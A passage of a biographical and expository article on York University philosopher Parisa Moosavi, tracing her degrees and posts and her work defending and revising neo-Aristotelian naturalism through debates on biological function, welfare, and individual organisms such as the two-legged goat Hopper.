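# Parisa Moosavi: philosopher of natural goodness and of the moral status of machines

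## Education, appointments and the theory Moosavi took up

Parisa Moosavi is a philosopher at York University in Toronto who works on ethics, the philosophy of biology and the ethics of artificial intelligence. Most of Moosavi's published work defends and revises neo-Aristotelian naturalism, the view that moral goodness in humans is an instance of natural goodness, which plants and animals also have. On this view, honesty is good in a person in roughly the way that deep roots are good in an oak. In a 2023 paper, Moosavi asked whether intelligent machines will ever matter morally for their own sake.

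### Degrees and posts

Moosavi earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence from Sharif University of Technology in Iran, then a master's from Virginia Tech in science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology work as social activities. Moosavi then completed a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Toronto in 2019. York University's staff page *Parisa Moosavi* lists all three degrees, but it gives a year only for the doctorate and no reason for the changes of field.

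Moosavi taught at the University of Toronto while still a graduate student. The university gave Moosavi a Superior Teaching award for 2017 for a summer course in bioethics. Its Faculty of Arts & Science praised the course's design and the handling of class discussion, and noted that students could comment on one another's work.

The dissertation was titled *From Function to Flourishing: Neo-Aristotelian Ethics and the Science of Life*. Its supervisors were Sergio Tenenbaum, who writes on practical reason and ethics, and Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology whose theory of purposes in living things Moosavi later used. The dissertation won the 2019 David Savan Dissertation Prize, a $1,000 award for an excellent philosophy thesis from the previous calendar year. The prize citation credited it with "originality, rigour, and good writing", according to the University of Toronto's *Parisa Moosavi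 Wins 2019 David Savan Dissertation Prize* (2020).

By the time of that announcement, in June 2020, Moosavi had moved across the city to York University as a postdoctoral fellow in Ethics and Artificial Intelligence. Moosavi already held the post on January 9, 2020, the date of the University of Toronto's *2020 Placement Job Talk* (2020), a notice for a talk called "Natural Goodness without Natural History". The fellowship probably began in the summer of 2019. York's philosophy department had advertised in *Two-Year Post-Doc in Ethics and AI* (2019) for a fellow to start on July 1, 2019, work under the philosopher Regina Rini, and teach a master's seminar on AI ethics to students of philosophy, computer science and data analytics. The advertisement names no candidate, but the department, subject and timing fit. Its list of research topics included "the moral status of artificial agents",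 the topic of Moosavi's 2023 paper.

Moosavi next took a tenure-track job at York University. In November 2019 the philosophy department advertised for a specialist in theoretical ethics who could also teach the ethics of AI, starting July 1, 2020 (York University's *Assistant Professor*). Moosavi was probably hired for this position, though that is again an inference. Moosavi was one of the two professors welcomed in the department's fall 2020 notice, *The Department of Philosophy is delighted to welcome two new professors*. York's university-wide announcement that September described Moosavi as still holding the fellowship and due to teach theoretical and applied ethics, including the ethics of AI, as an assistant professor. The University of Toronto's table of doctoral alumni lists the York position as tenure-track. As of May 2026, York's staff page still listed Moosavi as an assistant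 professor.

### What metaethics is about

Arguing that it is wrong to eat meat is ethics, while asking what it would mean for that claim to be true is metaethics. Anyone who doubts that salt dissolves in water can test this by stirring some into a glass of water, but no one can test the wrongness of cruelty that way. This raises the question of what, if anything, a person gets right by saying that cruelty is wrong.

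G. E. Moore held in 1903 that goodness is a real property but not a natural one, so scientific observation alone could never establish what is good. A. J. Ayer, writing in the 1930s, thought that moral sentences state no facts and only express feelings. Ethical naturalists reject both positions. They hold that there are moral facts and that these are part of the natural world, just as facts about salt are. They don't need Moore's non-natural property, but they have to explain which natural facts the moral ones are, and why such facts should have any bearing on what a person ought to do.

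Neo-Aristotelians try to explain how morality fits into the natural world by starting with plants and animals. We regularly judge living things to be good or defective members of their kind, and these judgments do not seem to express our feelings or to require anything outside nature. If judging a person's character is the same kind of judgment, then morality has a place in the natural world too. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that we learn what is good for a human being by asking what is characteristic of human life.

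### Roots, wolves and promises

The modern version owes most to the British philosopher Philippa Foot, whose short book *Natural Goodness* came out in 2001. Foot built on Peter Geach's observation in the 1950s that the word "good" works like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, so one has to know what kind of thing something is to judge whether it is big. Similarly, a thing is good only as a member of a kind, such as a knife or an oak, and the kind sets the standard.

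Foot argued that the standard for judging an oak comes from the oak's own way of living, whereas the standard for a knife comes from the people who use it. An oak is tall and heavy and stands in one place for centuries, so it needs deep, sturdy roots, and shallow roots are a defect. They are not a defect in a cactus, which lives by catching brief rain near the surface. A gardener might prefer a shallow-rooted oak because it is easier to dig out, but its roots would still be defective. Natural goodness is the goodness that a part or trait of a living thing has by the standards of that thing's own form of life. It is closely tied to flourishing, which is an organism's doing well as the kind of living thing it is. Flourishing need not involve feelings, since an oak can flourish without experiencing anything.

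Foot's animal examples include behaviour, and some of them look a little like morality. Wolves hunt in packs, and a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt is defective as a wolf. A honeybee that finds nectar but fails to do the dance that directs other bees to it is defective as a bee, although the bee itself may come to no harm. The bee example shows that a trait can be naturally good without benefiting the individual that has it. Without some such point, Foot could hardly extend her account from biology to justice or generosity, which often require some sacrifice.

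For the human case, Foot borrowed Elizabeth Anscombe's account of what promises are for. People constantly need to get one another to do things, often in the future and out of sight, and promises let them do this when force and affection cannot, which is most of the time. Much human good depends on people being able to rely on each other's word, so a person who breaks it whenever that is convenient has a defect, as the free-riding wolf has. Foot thought human good involves more than survival and reproduction, whereas a plant's good more or less comes down to these. Someone who decides against having children for the sake of some other good need not be defective.

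Rosalind Hursthouse, a philosopher from New Zealand, gave the theory a more systematic form in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), which came out before Foot's book but drew on papers in which Foot had already set out the main idea. Hursthouse proposed that when we evaluate a social animal we look at four things about it: its parts, its bodily operations, its actions, and its emotions and desires. We then ask how well these serve four ends:

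- the animal's own survival
- the continuance of its species
- its characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain
- the good functioning of its social group.

Plants have only the first two of these ends, and more complex animals have more of them. On Hursthouse's account, virtues such as courage and honesty are the character traits that serve the four ends in human beings.

An obvious objection to the theory is that a person, unlike a wolf, can know what their species needs and still ask, "Why should I care?" John McDowell made the point in 1995 by imagining a wolf that acquires the power to reason. The wolf can now step back from the pack's habits, and the fact that wolves need to hunt together no longer settles what this one has reason to do. Foot answered that reasoning about what to do is itself a human capacity, which a person can exercise well or badly by human standards. Someone who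 sees that a promise is binding and gives it no weight is already reasoning badly, so the sceptic has no neutral kind of reason to appeal to.

Hursthouse went further, conceding that other animals have one characteristic way of going on, while humans vary enormously and can change how they live. She said the characteristic human way of going on is a rational one, meaning whichever way humans can rightly see themselves as having reason to follow. That seems true to human life, but if the standard for humans is what they have good reason to do, it is less clear how much the comparison with wolves still explains.

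### Thompson's bobcat

All of this assumes that we can say how oaks, wolves and humans live. The American philosopher Michael Thompson analyzed such statements in "The Representation of Life" (1995), later revised for the book *Life and Action* (2008). Two of Thompson's examples are that the bobcat has four legs and that it breeds in spring. Thompson called these natural-historical judgments: general statements about a kind of living thing that can be true despite exceptions.

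These statements have an unusual logic. "The bobcat has four legs" cannot mean that all bobcats do, because then a single bobcat that had lost a leg in a trap would make it false. It does not mean that most do, either. "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true, even though most mayflies die long before they can breed. The statements also combine in a way that claims about most members of a species do not. If the bobcat has one feature and the bobcat has another, then the bobcat has both, but if 60% of a population have one feature and 60% have another, as few as 20% may have both. Adding "under normal conditions" does not help, because one must already know how bobcats live to say which conditions are normal for them.

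A whole set of such judgments, put together, describes what Thompson called a life-form, the kind of living thing an organism is. The life-form sets the standards for judging the individual, and the step from description to evaluation is short:

1. The bobcat has four legs.
2. This bobcat has three.
3. So this bobcat is defective in that respect.

Foot thought the inference needed a restriction, because only features that play some part in the life of a species ground evaluations of its members. A bobcat's four legs play such a part, since it gets its food by stalking and pouncing. Foot supposed, for the sake of the example, that the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird. A blue tit without the patch would then be unusual but not defective.

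Thompson also argued that we rely on life-forms before we evaluate anything. An amoeba that divides in two has reproduced, but when a human skin cell divides in much the same way, the person has only replaced some skin. To tell which is happening, we have to look beyond the dividing cell to the kind of organism whose life it is part of.

Anscombe had suggested in 1958 how one might carry this over to ethics. Human beings have thirty-two teeth, although the average number is certainly lower. Perhaps, in the same sense of "have", human beings have certain virtues, however many individuals lack them. But people have also always lied and made war, so the neo-Aristotelian needs a way to tell which general statements belong in the description of human life. Counting how many people do something won't settle this, for the same reason that counting fails with mayflies. Thompson thinks we know our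 life-form partly by living it, and not only by observation, as we know the bobcat's. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, describes the position as one that explains morality by human nature while denying that we can learn about the relevant parts of that nature from science. This denial is strange in a theory called naturalism, and much of Moosavi's work deals with the suspicion it arouses.

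### Publications

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists eight publications by Moosavi:

- 2017: "On the Relevance of Evolutionary Biology to Ethical Naturalism", in Gary Keogh (ed.), *The Ethics of Nature and the Nature of Ethics* (Lexington Books)
- 2018: "Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection", in John Hacker-Wright (ed.), *Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue* (Springer)
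- 2019: "From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness", *Philosophers' Imprint* 19
- 2020: "Is the Neo-Aristotelian Concept of Organism Presupposed in Biology?", in Martin Hähnel (ed.), *Aristotelian Naturalism* (Springer)
- 2020: "Natural Goodness without Natural History", *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*
- 2022: "Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as Ethical Naturalism", *Journal of Moral Philosophy* 19 (4)
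- 2023: "Will Intelligent Machines Become Moral Patients?", *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* 109 (1)
- 2024: "The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests", *Synthese* 203 (5)

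## 2018 to 2020: whether biology has room for flourishing

Moosavi's early papers answer critics who think that modern biology has no use for the idea of flourishing. The philosopher William Fitzpatrick made this case in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000), using elephant seals as one example. Males fight for control of a group of females, who mate only with the winner. The fights often injure the seals and sometimes kill them. Fitzpatrick held that fighting still has a biological function, because males that fight tend to leave more offspring, which has spread the genes behind the behaviour. On this view, all biological functions serve the replication of genes. Some also benefit the organism, but that is not what makes them functions. If Fitzpatrick is right, Foot was wrong to think that the function of an oak's roots is to help the oak flourish.

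Micah Lott, who defends Foot's theory, pointed out that reproduction is part of a seal's flourishing, so a fight that injures a seal can still help it flourish. Moosavi grants this but thinks other cases in Fitzpatrick's book are harder to explain away. In ant colonies, for instance, the queen and her sterile workers struggle over the ratio of males to females among the young. The struggle has an evolutionary function, although it doesn't increase the reproductive output of the individual ants or the colony.

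Other critics drew their objections from human behavior. Chrisoula Andreou observed that sociobiologists look for evolutionary functions in infanticide as well as in maternal love. Scott Woodcock argued that the most effective ways of keeping free-riders out of a cooperative group involve prejudice against outsiders. If natural goodness in humans were whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, it might include vile behavior such as infanticide and prejudice.

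In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* (2018), Moosavi argued that the critics who start with seals and the critics who start with humans pose the same dilemma. A neo-Aristotelian has to show both that natural goodness belongs to nature and that moral goodness is a case of it. If we define natural goodness by evolutionary function, it belongs to nature, but we have no reason to expect it to match our judgments about justice or kindness. If we instead define it to fit those judgments, we can no longer say what is natural about it.

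Lott and John Hacker-Wright, another defender of Foot, say that we learn what is good in a human life through practical reason, not biology. Moosavi agrees, but thinks this resolves only half of the dilemma, since it doesn't explain why such goodness counts as natural. Moosavi suggests that it is natural because plants and animals have the same kind of goodness. But the dilemma then returns for plants and animals, whose goodness has to be a real feature of them and also enough like moral goodness for the comparison to hold. Evolutionary functions are real features, but if Fitzpatrick is right, they have nothing to do with flourishing.

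### Why a different concept of function is not enough

Foot had said that the functions in *Natural Goodness* were not those of evolutionary biology, and Lott and Hacker-Wright give Fitzpatrick the same answer. Moosavi finds this answer insufficient because defining a function as a contribution to flourishing does not show that an oak has any flourishing for its roots to contribute to.

Lott and Hacker-Wright rely on Thompson's argument that we cannot recognize something as alive without some idea of its life-form. Moosavi replies that this argument concerns everyday thinking, which science often corrects. For example, most people expect a moving object to stop unless something keeps pushing it, but in Newtonian physics it keeps moving unless a force stops it. Defining biology as the study of living things does not help either. Organic chemistry began as the study of compounds found in organisms,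 and chemists attributed the peculiarities of these compounds to a vital force. When they found that the same compounds could come from non-living sources, they redefined the field around carbon and stopped appealing to a vital force.

A neo-Aristotelian therefore has to find out whether biologists need the idea of flourishing to explain anything. They might not, and Moosavi accepts that risk. Justice would be just as good, but neo-Aristotelians could no longer say that it is good in the way deep roots are.

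### Three accounts of what a heart is for

Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* (2019) begins with what philosophers of biology mean by "function". Moosavi compares their three main accounts, using the heart as an example.

On the dispositional account, a part's function is whatever it now contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The heart contributes to circulation by pumping blood, but it also makes a sound that helps doctors make diagnoses. The account provides no firm basis for calling the pumping a function and the sound a useful side effect, because the distinction depends on which capacity interests us. It also seems to imply that a heart that has stopped pumping has no function, since it contributes nothing, when we want to say that it has a function and is failing to perform it.

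The etiological account solves both problems by defining a trait's function as the effect that explains, through natural selection, why the trait exists. We have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so a heart that stops pumping is failing to do what hearts evolved to do. Fitzpatrick's account is of this kind, and Moosavi objects that it leaves out too much of biology. Physiologists and neuroscientists usually want to know what a part is doing for the body now, whatever its history.

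The newer organizational account bases a part's function on what it does in the present organism. A heart circulates blood, which carries nutrients to the body's cells, including the heart's own. Its organizational function is to help maintain the body, and by doing so it helps maintain itself. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin noted that this account explains how a heart's work helps keep that same heart in existence, which natural selection can't explain. Selection explains how the work of past hearts led to later hearts.

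Moosavi argues that biologists use organizational functions as well as etiological ones, and that nobody can identify an organizational function without some idea of the organism's flourishing. The argument is not meant to replace etiological functions, so the seals' fights keep the evolutionary function that Fitzpatrick attributed to them.

### Panic disorder and the welfare condition

Most supporters of the organizational account would reject that claim. They hope to define functions in purely causal terms, without saying that anything is good or bad for the organism. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set out the best-developed version in 2009. They require a causal circle, in which a system's activity helps produce the conditions for its own existence. A candle flame meets this condition, because its heat vaporizes the wax that feeds it. To exclude flames, they also require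 the system to have distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

The philosopher Justin Garson replied in 2017 that panic disorder meets both conditions. After an attack, people worry about having another, so they watch their bodies for warning signs. They mistake harmless sensations for the start of a catastrophe, which can bring on the next attack. They also avoid the place where the attack happened, so they have fewer chances to learn that it was safe. Each of these mechanisms helps in its own way to keep the disorder going, so each has a function by the causal definition, even though doctors regard panic disorder as a case of things going wrong.

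Garson offered the case as an argument against organizational functions. Moosavi takes it to show that the definition lacks a condition, which McLaughlin and Mark Bedau had already proposed on other grounds. Under this condition, a part has a function only if the system it belongs to has a welfare and benefits from what the part does. Welfare here means doing well as an organism. Panic disorder, unlike the people who have it, has no welfare, and the mechanisms that sustain it benefit nobody. McLaughlin called the assumption that organisms have a welfare "the metaphysical price" of functional explanation, and left it to scientists to decide whether to accept it.

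### Why welfare is more than staying alive

One could easily accept the welfare condition but remove its evaluative content by equating an organism's welfare with its continued existence. A trait like deceitfulness could then have an organizational function in humans whenever it helped someone survive, and the account would be useless to a neo-Aristotelian.

Moosavi answers with the example of an irregularly beating heart, which is malfunctioning even though it still circulates blood and the body goes on living. If welfare were only survival, malfunction would be impossible, because every part that contributed to survival would be working well and any part that contributed nothing would have no function to fail at. So we need to distinguish an organism that maintains itself well from one that does so badly.

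In 2015, Saborido and Moreno tried to draw this distinction causally, proposing that a malfunctioning part narrows the range of conditions in which the organism can survive. Moosavi asks what range we should compare it with. It can't be the organism's own earlier range, because the part may have been faulty from birth. It also can't be an unlimited range, since healthy people can't breathe under water and healthy sloths can't run like deer. The widest range the part could allow with the rest of the body unchanged is an unreliable standard too, because the rest of the body may also be defective.

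A wider range isn't always better, either. People with Laron syndrome, a rare inherited condition, have receptors that do not respond to growth hormone. They are very short, prone to obesity, and have metabolic and neurological problems. But studies suggest that they have a normal life span and a much lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes, and that the same insensitivity to the hormone protects them. Doctors still treat the insensitivity as a malfunction. Moosavi explains this by saying that growth and development are part of human flourishing too, so a way of staying alive that sacrifices them is not a good one for a human being.

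Moosavi argues that to say whether a part performs its function well, we have to know what it is for the organism to maintain itself well. That depends on what it is for an organism of that kind to do well in general, which neo-Aristotelians call flourishing.

This argument relies heavily on Laron syndrome, perhaps too heavily. The etiological account leads to the same verdict without appealing to flourishing, because growth-hormone receptors evolved to respond to growth hormone. It also leads to the right verdict on panic disorder if, as seems likely, natural selection did not favour the disorder's self-perpetuating mechanisms. Either example supports Moosavi only if doctors are judging by something other than evolutionary history, which they may well be, though the examples alone don't prove it.

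### How biology can use flourishing without defining virtue

Moosavi argues that biologists cannot tell us which traits are virtues, even if they rely on a concept of flourishing and virtue is part of human flourishing. Moosavi's reason is that a science can use a concept without being able to say everything that falls under it. Organizational functions concern self-maintenance, which is only one part of flourishing. Plants and animals also develop and reproduce, and human beings act for reasons. Moosavi agrees with Lott that understanding this last part requires practical wisdom, which people don't acquire by studying physiology.

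The opposite worry is that biologists would have to understand virtue before they could study the body. Moosavi answers that they need only partial knowledge of the other parts of flourishing. A physiologist may have to assume that people need memory and consciousness, but not that they ought to keep their promises. But moral development can matter to the study of the mind. If empathy is essential to moral development, a psychopath's lack of it cannot count as proper functioning, even if it helps the psychopath survive. Moosavi welcomes the conclusion that researchers in psychopathology should listen to philosophers about moral development.

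### The organism in evolution and development

The 2019 paper assumes that biologists need the concept of an organism. Lott and Hacker-Wright had said that evolutionary biology presupposes this concept, and Moosavi examined their claim in *Is the Neo-Aristotelian Concept of Organism Presupposed in Biology?* (2020).

It does not seem to be true of the Modern Synthesis, the dominant theory of evolution, which combines Darwin's ideas with genetics. If fast zebras escaped predators more often than slow ones, and so the herd got faster over the generations, Darwin would have said that the zebras had changed. The Modern Synthesis defines evolution as a change in the frequency of genes in a population, and it ignores differences in speed that have no genetic basis, on the ground that they have no lasting effect. Moosavi concludes that the theory neither explains organisms nor uses them to explain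 other things.

Evolutionary developmental biology, or evo-devo, gives the organism a larger role in evolution. The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard argues that new traits often begin when a developing organism adjusts to something unusual, like a goat born without forelegs that learned to walk and run on its hind legs. Genetic change can come later. In the 1950s Conrad Waddington exposed fruit flies to a shock early in their development, and some grew up with altered bodies. He bred from these flies for several generations, until the altered form appeared even without the shock. The flies already had genetic differences that normally didn't affect their bodies. The shock brought out the effects of these differences, so selection could act on them.

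Biologists disagree about how much this matters. When *Nature* asked in 2014 whether evolutionary theory needed a rethink, one group answered "Yes, urgently" and another "No, all is well". Moosavi therefore prefers to rely on developmental biology, where the organism's role is less disputed because few researchers still think of development as just the unfolding of a genetic program. Moosavi admits that an organism can actively shape its own development without having a flourishing in Foot's sense, and calls the chapter a first step.

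### Does the welfare condition describe biology?

The Italian philosopher Luca Corti agrees with Moosavi that norms don't follow from a causal circle. Corti (2023) points out in *Organizational normativity and teleology* that rain also depends on certain conditions, and nobody thinks that these conditions ought to hold. He regards panic disorder as a symptom of this larger problem. One could get from the causal circle to norms by assuming that the existence of a living system has value, and Corti mentions McLaughlin and Moosavi in connection with this assumption. But it would be an extra claim that needs its own argument, and with it the account might no longer count as naturalism.

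Moosavi had offered an argument of the required kind in 2019. If we can't make sense of biologists' talk of functions without assuming that organisms have a welfare, anyone who accepts that talk has already accepted the assumption. This assumption is also more modest than the one Corti describes, since things can go well or badly for a seal whether or not it is good that seals exist. Corti suggests that supporters of the organizational account might instead stipulate a link between organization and norms. Moosavi had also objected to stipulated definitions, arguing that they are of little use if they don't capture biologists' concept.

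Milan Ney denies that welfare is needed. In *Bio-Constructivism*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Ney (2025) defends a causal version of the organizational account and bases a theory of virtue on it. Ney takes two replies to cases like panic disorder from Moreno and Mossio. Such a disorder is a small self-maintaining system only loosely tied to the rest of the organism, and the organism tends to work against it. Ney also defines malfunction causally. A part malfunctions when it fails to do something that other parts rely on and the body responds without fully making up for the failure. Someone with a torn tendon, for example, feels pain and changes how they walk, but still walks less well than before.

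Ney's account partly meets Moosavi's demand for a standard of comparison, because it takes the standard from the workings of the body itself. It has more trouble with Laron syndrome. Ney uses an organism's life expectancy to measure how well its body has made up for a failure, so if people with the syndrome live as long as anyone else, their receptors would not count as malfunctioning. Ney could accept this result, having argued that we may have to give up intuitive judgments about function because of biology, just as we had to accept that we share an ancestor with snails.

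Moosavi and Ney both leave the final decision to science, so the answer depends on what biologists do now. Moosavi thinks they are committed to welfare unless they adopt a value-free definition and stick to it in awkward cases. But the awkward cases in the 2019 paper come from medicine, whose purpose is to help patients. A physiologist could explain how a receptor fails to bind a hormone without holding that this is bad for anyone. Moosavi has shown that medicine relies on an idea of doing well, but not yet that the rest of biology does.

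Another problem is what "natural" means. Pierre-Thomas Eckert (2026) remarks in *Character Education, Ethical Naturalism, and the Philosophy of Nature*, an unpublished conference draft, that attempts to unite ethics with the sciences often underestimate how much people disagree about what counts as natural. He cites a different paper by Moosavi as one of several examples, though he is otherwise sympathetic to Foot and Thompson. Moosavi would presumably answer that plants and animals are a safe place to start because nobody doubts that they are natural. That is true, but people who agree about this can still disagree about whether an oak's welfare is as natural as the oak.

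### From welfare to virtue

Even if every organism has a welfare, it does not follow that humans need virtue to do well. Moosavi claims only that if human flourishing requires virtue, as neo-Aristotelians believe, then no trait that conflicts with virtue can be working well. A critic could accept her claims about hearts and hormone receptors and still say that a healthy, contented swindler is flourishing. The Laron example is persuasive because hardly anyone denies that growing is part of human life, but there is no such agreement about honesty.

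Organizational functions are also an awkward model for the virtues, because they help maintain the organism that has them. Foot's honeybee may gain nothing from its dance, and a just person may lose a good deal by being just. Moosavi can reply that self-maintenance is only one part of flourishing, but it is the part for which the 2019 paper finds support in biology, and it resembles justice the least.

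Paul Bloomfield (2021), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, credits Moosavi with bringing evo-devo into Foot's kind of ethics but bases flourishing on evolutionary fitness instead. Fitness here means an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce, whether or not it succeeds. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor was luckier but no fitter. So Bloomfield can say that a person who chooses not to have children may still flourish, a view Foot had thought incompatible with evolutionary theory. His account ties flourishing more closely to science than Moosavi's does, but it brings back the dilemma of the 2018 chapter, because we still need a reason to expect that the traits that equip people to survive and reproduce will be the ones we admire morally.

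In the 2018 chapter, Moosavi also mentions a difficulty but sets it aside. Neo-Aristotelians have to show that the standards of practical reason depend on the human life-form in particular, rather than applying equally to any creature that could reason. Moosavi says they must settle this before their project can fully succeed.

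## 2020 to 2022: judging a single organism, and what makes the theory naturalist

In earlier papers, Moosavi defended the idea that organisms can flourish but said little about how to tell what flourishing is for a particular organism. Foot and Thompson look to the organism's life-form, so on their view this goat should have four legs because goats do. Moosavi challenged that answer in a talk at the University of Toronto in January 2020 and in a paper published the same year. In *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, Moosavi argues that the standard for judging a goat comes from that particular goat.

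### The standard account

Moosavi first restates Foot and Thompson's view as a test with three conditions. Hunting at dawn and dusk, for example, is naturally good in a bobcat if it meets all of them:

1. **Genericity:** "Bobcats hunt at dawn and dusk" is a true general statement about bobcats.
2. **Teleology:** Bobcats hunt at these hours in order to do something else that is good in a bobcat's life, such as stalking prey unseen. Something else that is good in their life, such as sharp eyesight, also serves hunting at these hours.
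3. **Independence:** These purposes do not depend on anyone's having made judgments about bobcats.

Genericity is not enough to make an exception defective. Minnesota winters are cold, but a mild one isn't defective. The second condition works in both directions because of cases like shearing. Moosavi imagines a breed of sheep that grow so much wool that they overheat unless someone shears them. These sheep have short wool in summer, and it does them good, but nothing else about them serves to keep their wool short. An unshorn sheep is therefore badly off but not defective.

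The third condition excludes artifacts, and Moosavi later applied this contrast between organisms and artifacts to intelligent machines. A carburetor mixes air and fuel so that the fuel burns properly, and the burning fuel moves the car. The parts of a car serve one another much as an animal's do, but the car moves in order to take us places. It can be true that cars have carburetors in order to burn fuel only because people have thought about cars, whereas bobcats would hunt at dusk for the same reasons even if nobody had ever heard of them.

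The teleology condition has to mention what is good, because cause and effect alone would also cover things that can't be defective. Geologists speak of the life cycle of a volcano, in which each stage helps bring about the next, but a volcano that never erupts has no defect. So the account can't define goodness from scratch. We have to assume, say, that survival is good for a tiger, and the account then helps us work out which of its features are good. Lott had imagined a hunter who spares a tiger because the fur on its face reminds him of his mother. The fur helps that tiger survive, but tigers don't generally have such faces, so on the standard account the fur is only lucky.

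### A goat with two legs

Moosavi's counterexample is the two-legged goat from West-Eberhard's work on development. The morphologist E. J. Slijper described it in 1942, and Moosavi calls it Hopper. Born without forelegs, Hopper grew large hind legs, a curved spine and an unusually big neck, and hopped rather like a kangaroo. It lived for a year before dying in an accident unrelated to its legs.

On the standard account, Hopper was defective because goats have four legs and use them to walk and find food. Moosavi doubts this, since Hopper seems to have managed perfectly well. The standard account also counts Hopper's swayed back and flattened ribcage as defects, because they would be bad for an ordinary goat, but Hopper could not have stayed upright and hopped without them.

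Moosavi rejects the suggestion that Hopper was defective because it was slower than other goats. Moosavi argues that the standard account would call Hopper defective even if it were just as fast, because hopping is not how goats move. Moosavi adds that we don't call goats defective for being slower than cheetahs, and that the speed of four-legged goats is just as irrelevant to Hopper. Foot and Thompson would deny that last claim, because Hopper is itself a goat.

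Changing what we say about goats doesn't seem to save the standard account. If we said only that goats have at least two legs, a goat that lost two legs in an accident and could no longer stand would have no defect either. We could instead divide goats into a four-legged kind and a two-legged kind. Many species come in several forms, and the standard account can allow for that when each form turns up regularly, but Hopper may be the only goat of its form. If a single animal is enough to establish a kind, Lott's tiger could establish a kind of tiger with a motherly face, and its lucky fur would become a natural good.

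Moosavi blames these difficulties on anti-individualism, the thesis that facts about an organism alone do not fix the standards for judging it. Thompson openly accepts this thesis. He holds that if an accident in a swamp produced a molecule-for-molecule copy of him, the copy would belong to no life-form, so nothing would settle whether the thing on its left side was an arm or a badly deformed wing.

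Moosavi does not discuss another repair. In *Are life forms real?*, Lockhart and Lott (2024) defend Thompson's life-forms against the philosopher Tim Lewens. They point out that a statement about a life-form can be conditional, so that its members do one thing in some circumstances and another in others. They also think an ornithologist who sees one unfamiliar bird swoop down on a mouse can learn how birds of that kind hunt, though later observations may correct the conclusion. In the same way, we might learn from Hopper that goats born without forelegs grow strong hind legs and hop. This would be a statement about goats in general, so it requires no new kind, and it doesn't excuse a goat that fails to adjust.

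The statement could still be true even if few such goats ever manage it, as Thompson's mayflies show. To show that the problem is common, Moosavi cites West-Eberhard's view that adjustments like Hopper's are widespread. That view also makes this repair more plausible. Moosavi could still say that Hopper would be doing well even if no other goat could do the same.

### Buying sweet lemons

Moosavi builds an alternative on Denis Walsh's theory of purpose, using a trip to the market as an example. In one case, you are walking through a market, happen to notice a store that sells sweet lemons, and buy some. In another, you already know about the store and go to the market to buy them. In both cases you buy lemons because you went to the market, but only in the second did you go in order to buy lemons.

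Walsh finds the difference in what would have happened in other circumstances. If the lemons had been out of sight at the back of the store, you would have missed them in the first case but still bought them in the second. In the second case, you would also have gone to another store if the lemons had been there instead, and you would have driven if you had been short of time. Walsh calls this pattern purposive invariance. The means vary with the circumstances and the goal so that they still lead to the goal.

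Walsh models this on James Woodward's account of causes, in which a cause explains its effect because changing the cause would change the effect in a regular way. A goal explains the means to it in a similar way, but in the opposite direction. This doesn't require a mind, and Walsh finds the same pattern in the systems that regulate body temperature. The goal doesn't have to be reached either. If the store has sold out of lemons when you arrive, you still went there to buy them. Moosavi can use this pattern in place of general statements about goats because it can be found in a single animal.

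### The modal-explanatory account

On Moosavi's modal-explanatory account, a feature is naturally good in an individual organism if it meets two conditions:

1. If the organism had the feature, the feature would serve something else that is good in that organism, and something else that is good in it would serve the feature. What makes it true that one thing serves another is a pattern of the kind Walsh describes.
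2. These purposes do not depend on the good of anything other than the organism.

Hopper's two-legged build helps it move around in many situations, and its large hind legs and curved spine help it move on two legs, so the build meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because we can explain all this by what is good for Hopper, without mentioning anyone else's interests. Having four legs would fail the first condition, because nothing in Hopper's anatomy is a means to walking on four legs, any more than it is a means to flying. So Hopper is not missing anything that would be naturally good in it. By contrast, an ordinary goat that has lost two legs is defective, because it has no enlarged hind legs or curved spine and, Moosavi says, its body still tends toward having four legs.

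The first condition is about what would be true if the organism had the feature, because otherwise nothing could lack a natural good. A tiger that has lost its night vision through injury may still have a reflective layer behind the retina, which serves seeing in the dark. Night vision would also help it hunt, so night vision is a good that it lacks. Wings might help it too, but they are not a good that it lacks, because no part of a tiger serves having wings. The account also settles the case of Thompson's copy in the swamp. The copy's arms are arms because its body is organized to use them that way.

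The verdict on Hopper depends on how we imagine it with four legs. If it had been born with forelegs, it would presumably have grown up like any other goat, and its forelegs would have been as useful as theirs. In that case four legs meet both conditions, and Hopper is defective. To get Moosavi's verdict that it isn't, we have to add forelegs to Hopper's actual body without changing anything else about it. Moosavi says in a footnote that any theory of such conditionals could fill in the details, but different ways of filling them in can give different verdicts.

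It is also unclear how an injured goat's body tends toward having four legs. The shopper who wants lemons changes plans when something gets in the way, but a goat that loses a leg doesn't grow another. Its spine and shoulders are suited to walking on four legs, but that doesn't mean its body adjusts in order to have four.

### Why the pendulum matters

Walsh's pattern alone does not show that anything is good. A pushed pendulum eventually comes to rest again, and a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl from almost any starting point. Both tend toward an end state despite disturbances, but a pendulum held to one side is not defective, because being at rest does it no good. Moosavi therefore calls the pattern "perseverance", to avoid implying a real purpose, and requires that the ends be good for the organism.

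We therefore need some idea of what is good for a goat before we can apply the account to Hopper. Moosavi accepts this and points out that Foot and Thompson need such an idea too. Moosavi's account differs from theirs only in how it gets from a general good, such as survival, to the particular features that are good in an animal. Moosavi's argument that biologists must assume organisms have a welfare could supply the general good, but then the objections to that argument would also apply to this account.

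### Welfare, health and disability

Moosavi suggests that an account of natural goodness could help us understand welfare, health and disability, even if moral virtue turns out not to be a natural good. The paper develops this idea only briefly, and only for disability. Scott Woodcock had objected that, on Foot's theory, anyone who lacks an ability typical of humans is defective. "Humans have a sense of hearing" seems to be a true natural-historical judgment, so someone born deaf would count as defective however well their life was going.

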